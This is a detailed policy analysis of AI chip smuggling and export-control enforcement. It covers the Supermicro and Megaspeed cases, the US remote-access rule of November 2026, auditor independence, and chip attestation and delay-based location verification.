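Anonymous smugglers' accounts are weak evidence of how often such checks fail, because smugglers who were caught had less reason to boast. Nobody has published how many sites the two companies visited or how many customers failed, but a made-up example shows how much it could matter if a few smugglers pass. Suppose inspectors visit 100 customers, ten of whom are smuggling, and the check catches half of the smugglers and never accuses an honest customer. Ninety-five customers pass, including five smugglers, so passing the check reduces the chance that a given customer is smuggling from 10 percent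 to about 5 percent. That could help a seller decide where to look next, but it would be a weak basis for releasing a billion-dollar order.

The 74 servers in Taiwan's smuggling case of August 2026 would hold 592 accelerators at eight chips each. An ordinary sample could detect a loss of this size. At a data centre with 1,250 servers, an inspector would have to check about 50 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 74 were missing. Taiwanese investigators are also looking into Supermicro. Tom's Hardware reports that they raided some of the company's offices and the homes of six people. Supermicro disputes that its premises were raided and says it gave the police access to employees' computers.

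Prosecutors in Singapore have brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a director of one company and chief operating officer of another, over the purchase of 917 servers. At eight chips each, the servers would hold more than 7,300 accelerators. *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the two companies bought them from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by Aperia. Singapore had charged Aperia and three other firms in July over allegedly false claims made when buying servers. The charges concern fraud and the proceeds of crime, and the investigation has not found that the servers reached China.

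Investigators in such cases need the seller's records, which may be in another country. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it had been investigating Supermicro and had received only limited cooperation. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive, Mint reported.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, and took its present name in 2023. It has subsidiaries in several countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation of October 2025, which put Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia processors at roughly $2 billion. The newspaper reported allegations that Megaspeed had either made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported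 them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. A count of chips could reveal re-export but not rental to Chinese customers, since rented servers would stay at their recorded locations.

The first investigation of Megaspeed was in 2024, and an on-site check followed in June 2025. In October 2025 Singapore's police said they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law, after a US senator asked the Commerce Department to find out whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips. Nvidia has said it located and counted Megaspeed's chips, but operators of data centres that were supposed to house them have disputed those locations. Press reports have also described a gap of about 50,000 units in sales figures.

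Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it accused Bloomberg of publishing "misleading information and incorrect insinuations" about possible illegal transfers. It said inspections and reviews by Nvidia and by US and Malaysian authorities had found no evidence of illicit transfers or other illegal activity. The company reposted the statement on 9 November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

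Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there, re-exported processors and servers it had imported for local data centres. After months of work, the authorities have not established whether it did. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that the hardware left Malaysia. In Singapore, the Home Affairs Ministry said on 31 October 2026 that its investigation was continuing. The Straits Times article *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* cites a November Financial Times report that US authorities had considered putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but had delayed a decision.

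On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced another count of its chips. Its chairman and chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said that an American law firm would lead the "comprehensive census" and independently verify the company's compliance with export controls. Megaspeed did not state in the announcement how many chips it owns, which models they are, what BIS had examined during its inspections, or whether BIS had identified any violations.

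### Why several counts did not settle the matter

A chip count is informative when compared with the number of chips that should be there. That number is not public for Megaspeed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia's count, or any government's, covered every chip Megaspeed had bought or only those at the sites inspectors visited.

The reported gap of 50,000 units looks like the missing comparison, and it is too large to dismiss as routine repairs. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, only a fleet of about 11 million chips would produce 50,000 replacements in a year. But the gap could have other innocent explanations. One set of figures may record orders and the other deliveries. A chip that reached Megaspeed inside another company's server may be listed under the server builder's name. "Units" can also mean either chips or whole servers, and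 if the two sets of figures used the word differently, they could be out by a factor of eight. Serial numbers would distinguish these explanations from diversion, which the difference between two totals cannot do.

Separate counts are also hard to add up. Suppose inspectors find 30,000 of a company's accelerators in Malaysia in June and 30,000 in Indonesia in September. Unless someone compares the serial numbers, nobody can tell whether the company owns 60,000 chips or moved the same 30,000 over the summer. The same problem affects the dispute about locations. Nvidia may have counted chips that were moved out before a journalist called the building's operator. Or the operator may only rent out the rooms and not know what is inside a tenant's servers. To find out who is right, someone independent would have to visit all the disputed sites at about the same time with Nvidia's list of serial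 numbers, and publish how many matched.

An inspectors' finding of "no evidence of illegal activity" means something different in each country. Malaysia has required permits for exporting and transshipping advanced US accelerators only since July 2025, so a server that left before then needed no such permit, and investigators would have none to look up. According to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*, Singapore has no rule against transferring the chips to companies abroad, which helps explain why its police look for fraud and false declarations. US law restricts re-export to China, but until the rule of November 2026 it mostly did not cover renting chips in a data centre abroad to a Chinese customer. All three governments could therefore have found no violation of their own laws even if Chinese companies had been using the chips.

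This is the main limit on the new census. If the law firm obtains the purchase records, finds every serial number and has the chips identify themselves, it could come close to disproving the claim that Megaspeed shipped chips to China. It would need contracts, bills and login records to address the claim about Chinese users. The review of compliance practices that Megaspeed has promised might cover those documents, but the company has not described the review's scope.

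The company's management records are also worth checking. The Straits Times reports that a managing director left in November 2023, but Megaspeed later said, in a statement quoted by Ekonomist, that she left a management post in August 2025. She may have held more than one position. The dates matter to an auditor because they determine who was answerable for the purchases made between them.

### Announced visits, paid inspectors and photographs

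The August 2025 audit suggests how much advance notice helps a cheat. If Sun's figures are accurate, he planned on 100 people for 2,107 units, or about 21 units each. That could be a few days' work once the replicas exist, though making them must take much longer. An unannounced visit early in the scheme might have found an empty warehouse. By December the replicas were already in storage, and prosecutors allege that Sun and one other broker prepared that display themselves. A surprise visit then would still have left less time to change labels, but an inspector who couldn't tell a replica from a server might have passed the warehouse anyway. Short notice and a test of whether the machines work are therefore more effective together than either is alone.

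No test helps if the inspector does not want to find anything. If c is the chance that the inspector is compromised, the detection probability becomes:

detection probability = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − qp)^n]

With c at 20 percent, even a perfect examination of every chip detects a fraud only 80 percent of the time. Adding a second inspector from another organisation would raise that to at most 96 percent, provided that the two are compromised independently of each other. That independence was probably missing at Company-1, where the same few people allegedly chose one auditor and had another entertained, so passing both audits was not much better evidence than passing one.

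Being paid by the company under inspection is a milder conflict of interest than accepting its hospitality, and most financial auditors work on that basis. The law firm Megaspeed has hired has a reputation to protect, and its lawyers could be prosecuted if they knowingly gave false results to US authorities. But the client usually decides what happens to the findings. Brian Burke, a litigator who has led hundreds of internal investigations, told Gerut that sharing lawyers' confidential work with one outsider can waive its legal protection against everyone, including regulators and people suing the company. So a company may have a legal reason to withhold even a favourable inventory from the governments it wants to convince. An inspector working for the verifying body would not have this problem. Supermicro's own auditors had a different one, because they worked for the seller, which stood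 to lose a customer worth $2.5 billion.

Photographs are limited evidence because whoever takes them chooses what they show. A photograph of the display in August 2025 could have shown boxes with the right labels in a warehouse, but not that the machines worked. An old photograph also looks much like a new one. An auditor who cannot travel would do better with a live video call, asking staff to find and open servers whose serial numbers the auditor picks during the call. That would establish that the images were recent and that staff had not chosen what to show, though it would give little evidence that a convincing board worked. The surveillance footage from December was more useful to investigators because it recorded hours when nobody was presenting anything to an inspector. Prosecutors published stills from it that they say show Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas.

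## Who carries out the audits, and what can they demand to see?

Nobody today has both a general right to enter foreign data centres and the technical means to recognise a fake chip. BIS can punish a company that turns its officers away, but US law gives those officers no power to force their way into a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia can identify its own products, but it may lose a customer whenever it reports a violation. The table compares five possible auditors, the last of which, a certified independent body, does not yet exist for chip inventories.

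| Auditor | Legal access | Technical skill | Who pays | What it loses by reporting a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS officers | Can demand export records under US law; need consent to enter a site abroad | Good at documents and investigations; need the chip designer's help to authenticate chips | US taxpayers | No income, though a finding can strain relations with the host country |
| Host government | Can search premises if it suspects a breach of its own law | Customs and police skills; may lack the seller's serial numbers | Its own taxpayers | Investment, and perhaps easier access to US chips |
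| Chip designer or server maker | Whatever its sales contracts allow | Has the factory records and diagnostic tools | Itself, out of sales | The customer |
| Law or accounting firm | Whatever its client allows | Good at contracts and accounts; has to hire engineers | The operator | The client's fees |
| Certified independent body | Whatever a law, licence or treaty grants | Whatever the certification tests | A levy, a state or the operator | Little, if the operator cannot choose or dismiss it |

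### Governments, sellers and hired firms

BIS gains access to foreign sites mainly by threatening to cut off supply. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, a foreign government has 60 days to let a requested check go ahead. If it doesn't, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. If the government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS can move to put the company on the Entity List, which can stop most exports to it. The threat is serious for a company that wants more American chips, but it means little to a shell company whose owners plan to abandon it after one large purchase.

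BIS also has few people for this work. In the early 2020s it had roughly ten export control officers posted abroad and completed on the order of a thousand end-use checks a year, covering every kind of controlled export. It may have hired more officers since. Shavit assumed that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. At that pace, ten officers who did nothing else could examine a sample of 59 chips at each of about 170 sites a year. Because they also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and other goods, BIS depends on sellers and host governments to tell it where to look.

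A host government can send police into a warehouse and seize computers, but it may not know who bought the chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose the companies that buy its processors, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Such a list would have helped when Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, a case the article also mentions. Gigabyte confirmed that the servers had first gone to a Malaysian customer but did not name it.

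Data centres bring investment, so host governments have a reason not to inspect them too closely. The United States is trying to counter that incentive. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. A government that uncovers diversion might gain credit for cooperating, or its findings might be used as evidence that the country is a diversion risk. Until BIS says how it will treat such reports, cautious officials may still prefer not to uncover diversion.

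Nvidia already visits some customers' sites to carry out post-shipment verifications. On 30 November 2026 it said it would continue these visits and would require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the company also created posts for a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president whose team will assess the national security risks of products, services and customers.

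Nvidia changed its new compliance chief's reporting line before anyone had taken the job. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, left his post briefly in November. While he was away, the trade compliance team reported directly to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, and a new board committee added oversight (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*). The new compliance chief was originally going to report to a board committee (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*). Under the plan of 30 November, the officer will report to Huang, who is back in his post, and to the board.

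Whom a compliance officer reports to matters most when an audit threatens a large sale. An officer who answers only to the directors can hold an order even if the chief executive objects, but one who answers to the chief executive has to persuade the person who is responsible for sales. A second reporting line to the board helps only if the directors would protect an officer who used it. Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants worked to get compliance holds lifted at Supermicro.

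A law or accounting firm has the expertise to review contracts and bills and can enter any site its client controls, but it cannot compel the client's landlord or customers to answer questions. The client usually decides who sees the findings, so Megaspeed's planned census will be more convincing if the company agrees in advance to hand over the results, whatever they are.

### The rule of November 2026

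American law now makes sellers do part of the auditor's work by requiring them to screen customers. BIS's interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before then, the government had imposed similar duties only in particular deals or agreements with particular countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026).

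A seller now needs a licence to supply a foreign data centre if it knows that the site gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The rule also applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under US arms embargoes, and to any company whose ultimate parent is from any of these places. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

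Each H100 counts for 15,832 TPP, so a data centre could rent up to 757 of them to Chinese customers without crossing the threshold. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold to 95 eight-chip servers, 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s. At about 10 kilowatts each, the 95 servers would draw roughly 1 megawatt, excluding cooling. BIS's May 2025 guidance had pointed exporters to data centres above 10 megawatts, so a rental that now needs a licence could fit in a site a tenth of that size.

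The threshold applies to the combined capacity that Chinese customers can use, whatever the size of the site, so ten customers renting 100 H100s each would exceed it. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites whose networks let them work as a single pool, so splitting a contract between two connected halls doesn't help an operator stay below the threshold. If two unconnected neoclouds each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, both would apparently stay below it, and an auditor who saw the books of only one would not learn of the other rental.

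To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the seller must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. The records must cover direct and indirect ownership and control. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. For the Johor server, the seller would have to ask the neocloud who rented the machine, and the neocloud would have to find out who controlled the intermediary.

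Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the restriction also covers a customer from another country that uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company. Ownership records would not reveal this, so someone would have to examine what the customer does with the chips.

If a data centre crosses the threshold after delivery, its owner or operator must get the licence, even if it played no part in importing the chips. Sellers must warn customers of this. Computing power that runs only commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, is exempt. To verify a claim to the exemption, an auditor would have to establish that the chips did nothing else.

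The rule also addresses diversion of the chips themselves by now requiring sellers to get a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some approved companies, but BIS's summary lists only the five. BIS will decide applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its authorities work with BIS.

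Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence under this part if the seller sends BIS a monthly report, due on the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review's list of the report's contents includes the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date, but not serial numbers. BIS could therefore learn that 800 B200s went to an American company's building in Johor in March, but an inspector who later found 800 B200s there would need the maker's records to tell whether they were the same chips.

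### What became of on-site inspection

The new duties concern information. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor the National Law Review's account mentions a duty to open a data centre to inspectors or hire an outside auditor. A seller might comply by collecting documents that the data centre wrote about itself, but these may be unreliable, like the allegedly false leases in the Supermicro case. BIS can still request an end-use check, and it can attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring the operator to accept audits. In the five countries, however, an American-owned site that needs no licence is not subject to such conditions.

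The rule also abolished a programme that provided for inspections. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended to data centres a scheme in which the agency approves a foreign customer in advance, so that sellers do not need a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the customer has to agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) amended the scheme and added conditions for large operators working in several countries. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, still required these operators to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. They also barred some operators from placing more than 25 percent of their computing power outside a defined group of countries. The notice requirement would help an inspector, because a chip found in a new country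 without prior notice would be evidence of a violation, whoever was using it.

The November rule removed the data centre authorisation, although BIS's general programme for approved customers remains. The number of inspections lost depends on how many data centres had the authorisation. It gave operators a reason to admit inspectors, because approval made buying chips easier. Under the replacement, sellers have a reason to ask questions, but an operator that has already bought its chips can ignore those questions until it wants to buy more.

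### Legal objections

Lawyers doubt that BIS had the authority to issue the whole of this rule. The agency used to tell cloud companies that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider shipped nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Nvidia says it supports legislation to authorise the new controls.

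BIS gets around the difficulty by regulating the hardware. It treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations already cover. This argument is fairly strong for a new shipment, since BIS can require a licence based on what the buyer intends to do with the goods. It is weaker for chips that have been in Johor for two years, when the owner stays the same and only the customer renting them changes.

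There is also a dispute over rentals that began before the rule. BIS claims that its October 2023 controls already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that violated this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS had confirmed in May 2026 that the 2023 controls apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its new claim extends them to companies that rent chips without buying any. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable.

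Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has warned neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49 percent. That limit would satisfy the 50 percent test but not necessarily the new one. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 49 percent is 4,900 chips, more than six times the new threshold. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s stays below the new threshold but fails the older test. An auditor therefore needs to know the site's total capacity as well as how much each customer rents.

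Parts of the rule are also unclear. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose or say which prohibition the licence would lift.

The rule also has an unusual origin. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to enforce the rule, and it may be reluctant to assign its few inspectors to a policy that other departments wrote.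 If a court struck the rule down, sellers could still demand customer records through their contracts, but data centres would have less reason to agree.

### What certification would involve

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires independent testing for some chip sales to China. Under its January 2026 rule, an outside laboratory must confirm the technical capabilities of the chips in every shipment before export. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the companies involved, and no company from China or another embargoed country may control it. The laboratory only tests the chips' capabilities before export, so its certificate is not evidence of where the chips go afterwards.

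Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 propose rules for checking AI systems. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would also receive complaints about the auditors. SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. As introduced, neither bill covers chip inventories, and an auditor qualified to test a hiring system for bias may not know how to tell a B200 chip from a replica.

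A certifier of chip auditors would therefore have to test directly whether candidates can recognise replicas, by mixing some among working servers and asking candidates to find them. A candidate who recognises 29 replicas out of 29 has shown, with 95 percent confidence, a recognition rate of at least 90 percent. The replicas should come from several workshops, since a candidate might know only the flaws in one workshop's replicas. The test would also show how often a candidate mistakes a real server for a replica.

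Chip auditors would need stricter independence rules than the January laboratories. The conditions PolicyRisk lists do not address who chooses the laboratory or pays its fee, so an exporter might favour whichever one was easiest to satisfy. The regulator could instead assign chip auditors at random and pay them from a levy on operators. The cost would be small. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year, including travel (an assumed figure), and examines 1,000 chips a year, a sample of 59 costs about $18,000. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, that is less than $2 per chip.

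Rotating audit firms limits the damage that one dishonest or careless auditor can do. Like a second inspector, a new firm gives the regulator another chance to catch a fraud, if the two firms' failings are unrelated. Rotating more often would shorten the time a fraud could last, but each new firm would have to learn the site's layout and records.

Auditors also need to be liable for their reports. A firm that knowingly certified fake servers could face prosecution, and one that skipped required checks could lose its certificate and pay a fine. Unlimited liability for every missed chip would go too far, because a sample of 59 will sometimes miss a 5 percent loss even when the auditor does everything correctly. The law would also have to prevent operators from suing auditors for reporting suspicions in good faith.

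The auditor should send its findings to the regulator and the operator at the same time. The operator could comment on the findings but not edit or withhold them. The auditor would also report any checks it could not complete, for example because a room was locked or staff could not produce a server. If the operator ended the contract early, both it and the auditor would have to explain why. This would prevent an operator from dismissing auditors until it found one who saw no problem.

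Data centres will object that auditors could learn their customers' names and the design of their systems. An auditor could keep most of this information on site and send the regulator only the serial numbers it checked, the test results and any discrepancies, with fuller records available if an investigation began. Certified auditors might also reduce the exposure created by the November rule, which requires a neocloud to show its customer screening to the company that sells it chips. That company may also supply the neocloud's competitors. An independent auditor could read the same records and tell the seller only whether the Chinese customers' share exceeds the limit, but BIS would have to accept the auditor's certificate as sufficient information about the data centre's customers.

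## What can a chip prove about its identity, firmware and location between visits?

Even a certified auditor would see a data centre on only a few days a year. Between visits, the cheapest evidence comes from the chips. Many modern accelerators can identify themselves over a network with a signature that no replica can produce, and the time a signed reply takes to arrive sets a maximum distance to the chip. Both checks work only while the chip has power and a network connection, and only if its secret key has never left it.

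### How a chip identifies itself

Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The chip makes signatures with the private key, which stays inside it. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. The manufacturer also issues a certificate stating that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. A buyer can then confirm the chip's origin without paperwork on who has held it since. The German chipmaker Infineon puts keys into its products at the factory for this reason, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

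The chip also measures its own firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The measurement is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from all of the firmware. Even a slight change to the firmware gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to write altered firmware that produces the original hash.

To test the chip, a verifier sends it a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before. The chip signs this number together with its measurements. If it signed the measurements alone, an operator could record the reply, ship the chip to China and answer the next challenge with the recording.

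The verifier then checks that the certificate came from the manufacturer, that the signature covers the new number, and that the measurements match the manufacturer's reference values. According to NVIDIA (2026), the company generates a file of expected measurements each time it builds a new version of a chip's firmware. Software on the server sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with that file and returns a pass or a fail.

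A correct response to a challenge proves that a genuine chip with known firmware answered. Automated challenges cost almost nothing to send, so a verifying body could test every chip on its list each day, whereas a visiting inspector can check only a sample.

A pass doesn't show where the chip is, who is renting it or whether the operator has undeclared chips. It also doesn't show that the firmware is secure, because firmware can match the reference values and still contain a flaw that its manufacturer hasn't found.

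### Signs of tampering

Hardware is tamper-resistant if it makes a secret hard to extract, for example by wiping the key when a sensor detects an intrusion. It is tamper-evident if an intrusion leaves marks. The foil seal under the lid of a medicine bottle is tamper-evident because it shows whether someone has opened the bottle, though it does little to stop them.

Inspectors rely mostly on the marks that tampering leaves. On an enclosure, they can look for broken seals and scratched or mismatched screws. On a circuit board, they can compare the parts with the manufacturer's photographs and look for fresh solder, added wires or a heat sink that someone has removed and put back. A chip's package may show cracks, drill marks or a serial number that someone has ground off and reprinted. Legitimate repairs leave some of the same traces, so inspectors also need the maintenance records. Altered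 firmware leaves no visible trace, so an inspection should include attestation even when every seal is intact.

Researchers have broken some hardware protections, including some on commercial processors. Such attacks weaken trust in a signature less if an attacker has to work on each chip separately. An operator that had diverted 500 chips and wanted the declared site to keep answering checks on their behalf would then have to extract 500 keys without ruining the chips, since it wants to use them elsewhere. A flaw that an attacker could easily exploit on every chip of a model would be far worse. Until the manufacturer fixed the flaw and issued new keys, a valid signature from that model would not show that the key was still inside the chip.

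A copied key can be detected if the same identity replies from two places at once, but a careful smuggler would avoid this by keeping the real chip offline. Scrapped chips are another source of keys. Maarten Bron of the testing company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the identifiers of a decommissioned chip could in theory make another processor pass for it. A chip register should therefore mark a chip's identity as retired when its owner scraps it, and raise an alarm if that identity replies again.

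### How delay limits distance

A delay-based location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a challenge and times the signed reply. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 500 kilometres.

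Suppose a landmark in Singapore challenges the server in Johor, across the strait. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply within 5 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. It doesn't show whether the chip is in Johor, in Singapore or on Sumatra, but enforcing export controls may not require that. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats this narrower task of showing that a chip is outside a restricted country as the one worth starting with.

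Ruling out a forbidden place is harder near borders. The table gives the slowest reply that would still rule one out. The distances for Seoul and Gdansk come from IAPS.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Slowest acceptable reply at light speed | Slowest acceptable reply in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | about 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | about 600 km | 4 ms | 6 ms |
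| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | about 100 km | 0.7 ms | 1 ms |

A 5-millisecond reply to the Seoul landmark would rule out Qingdao if the signal travelled by fibre, but not if a cheater used a faster radio link.

An operator can make a chip seem farther from a landmark by delaying its replies. Sending the traffic through a proxy or a virtual private network disguises the chip's internet address, but it also lengthens the trip, so it can't make the chip seem nearer. To do that, the operator would need a device near the landmark that holds a copy of the chip's key. The device could answer promptly from Johor while the chip worked in Shenzhen, so the location check is only as reliable as the hardware that protects the key.

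The chip also has to produce its signature while the clock is running. Every millisecond it spends signing adds 150 kilometres to the distance limit at light speed. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if a cheat can't make the chip sign faster. A later implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, notes that most accelerators can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor has to do it for them. That processor must pass on only messages the accelerator has signed. If it could answer alone, the landmark would measure the distance to the processor instead of the accelerator.

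Chips often fail the strict version of the test even when they are where they are supposed to be. IAPS applied the light-speed limit to real network timings and found that chips fairly close to a landmark might fail to prove they were nearby in more than half of cases. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one example, data travelling from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 kilometres apart, covered 11,050 kilometres by way of Stockholm and Munich. A slow reply therefore leaves open whether a chip is in China.

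The implementation plan reduces such failures by first measuring how long signals take to travel between landmarks. Because the landmarks' positions are known, these measurements show how far a signal usually travels in a given time, and the plan sets the limit so that about 95 percent of them fall within it. Each landmark then challenges the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. The results from several landmarks together define a region where the chip probably is.

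Calibration introduces its own errors. If each landmark has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly excluding the chip's true position, at least one of five landmarks will do so about 23 percent of the time. The plan therefore uses a method that tolerates some bad measurements, and it flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist for hours or days. IAPS warns that an operator could also exploit calibration by using a private fibre line that avoids the usual detours and queues. Replies could then arrive faster than the landmarks expect, making the chip seem closer than it is, though never closer than the light-speed limit allows.

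Satellite positioning is far more precise, but GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a metal rack, and researchers have shown that about $200 of equipment can feed a receiver false ones. The implementation plan suggests that sites near a border use an antenna for Europe's Galileo satellites, which broadcast authenticated signals.

### Servers, costs and tests

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers for three years. Renting existing capacity from cloud companies may explain part of the difference. Even $12.5 million would buy only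 about 25 to 42 eight-chip servers at $300,000 to $500,000 each.

The location of the landmarks matters more than their number. The implementation plan calls for placing them close together around Taiwan and South Korea and connecting them directly to the internet providers that serve the data centres. In some countries, providers send even domestic traffic abroad and back, which would make a chip inside the country appear to be abroad.

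Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the check on Nvidia H100s, using servers from Google Cloud Run. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites the demonstration as a reason to adopt the method. The demonstration shows that the chips can carry out their side of the check, but the evidence on accuracy comes from studies of ordinary machines on the internet. One study located computers in Europe to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and another reached similar precision in the United States with 450. According to the implementation plan, accuracy still needs testing in the countries where the chips are allowed to be.

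IAPS expects the check to deter most cheats, but not a state that is willing to spend heavily and does not care about being caught. For a smuggler, leaving the chip disconnected from the landmarks is cheaper than building private fibre lines.

### When a chip stops answering

A chip that has been diverted to China and never contacts a landmark produces no suspicious reading, so the verifier has to treat the lack of contact as evidence of diversion. This evidence is weaker the more often chips that haven't been diverted also fail to make contact.

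Suppose smugglers have taken 100 of 10,000 chips, and 95 of those 100 never answer. In a given week, 198 of the other 9,900 chips (2 percent) are also silent. A silent chip then has a 32 percent chance of being smuggled (95 out of 293). If only 20 of the other chips are still silent after a month, the chance rises to 83 percent (95 out of 115). These rates are invented, but fewer innocent explanations remain the longer a chip stays silent.

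A chip may stop responding for ordinary reasons. It may be under repair, in a crate or waiting for a building to get power. Someone may have changed a firewall, which would normally block the landmarks' messages unless the owner lets them through. A cable or the landmark itself may have failed. A bank or defence contractor may keep its machines off outside networks altogether, so they need to be checked by visits instead. Owners can report planned shutdowns, sales and disposals in advance, and the verifier can look at which chips stopped responding together. If a whole data centre goes offline at once and returns the next morning, the network probably failed. But someone should visit if 63 servers in different racks stop responding on the same night while the servers around them still respond.

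A deadline for the first reply would help detect chips that never reach a data centre. If Supermicro had required every server to report within 90 days of delivery, it could have had a long list of Company-1's overdue servers before anyone set up a replica. Company-1 might have blamed a delayed building, but the auditors could have checked that explanation.

The method shows almost nothing before that first reply. Avellar and Grunewald note that it reveals little during shipping and storage, and suggest using it as a first alarm that prompts a video or on-site inspection.

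US authorities have used trackers to fill some of this gap. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the authorities had secretly put location devices in selected shipments they thought likely to be diverted (published in The Nation (Thailand) as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). In one 2024 case, people in the supply chain described large trackers on the boxes of Dell servers and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Smugglers know about the trackers, and one source had seen images and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Super Micro servers. A tracker reports only its own position, so if a reseller leaves it in a Malaysian warehouse, the shipment will seem to have stayed there. How often the authorities use trackers is unknown.

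### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

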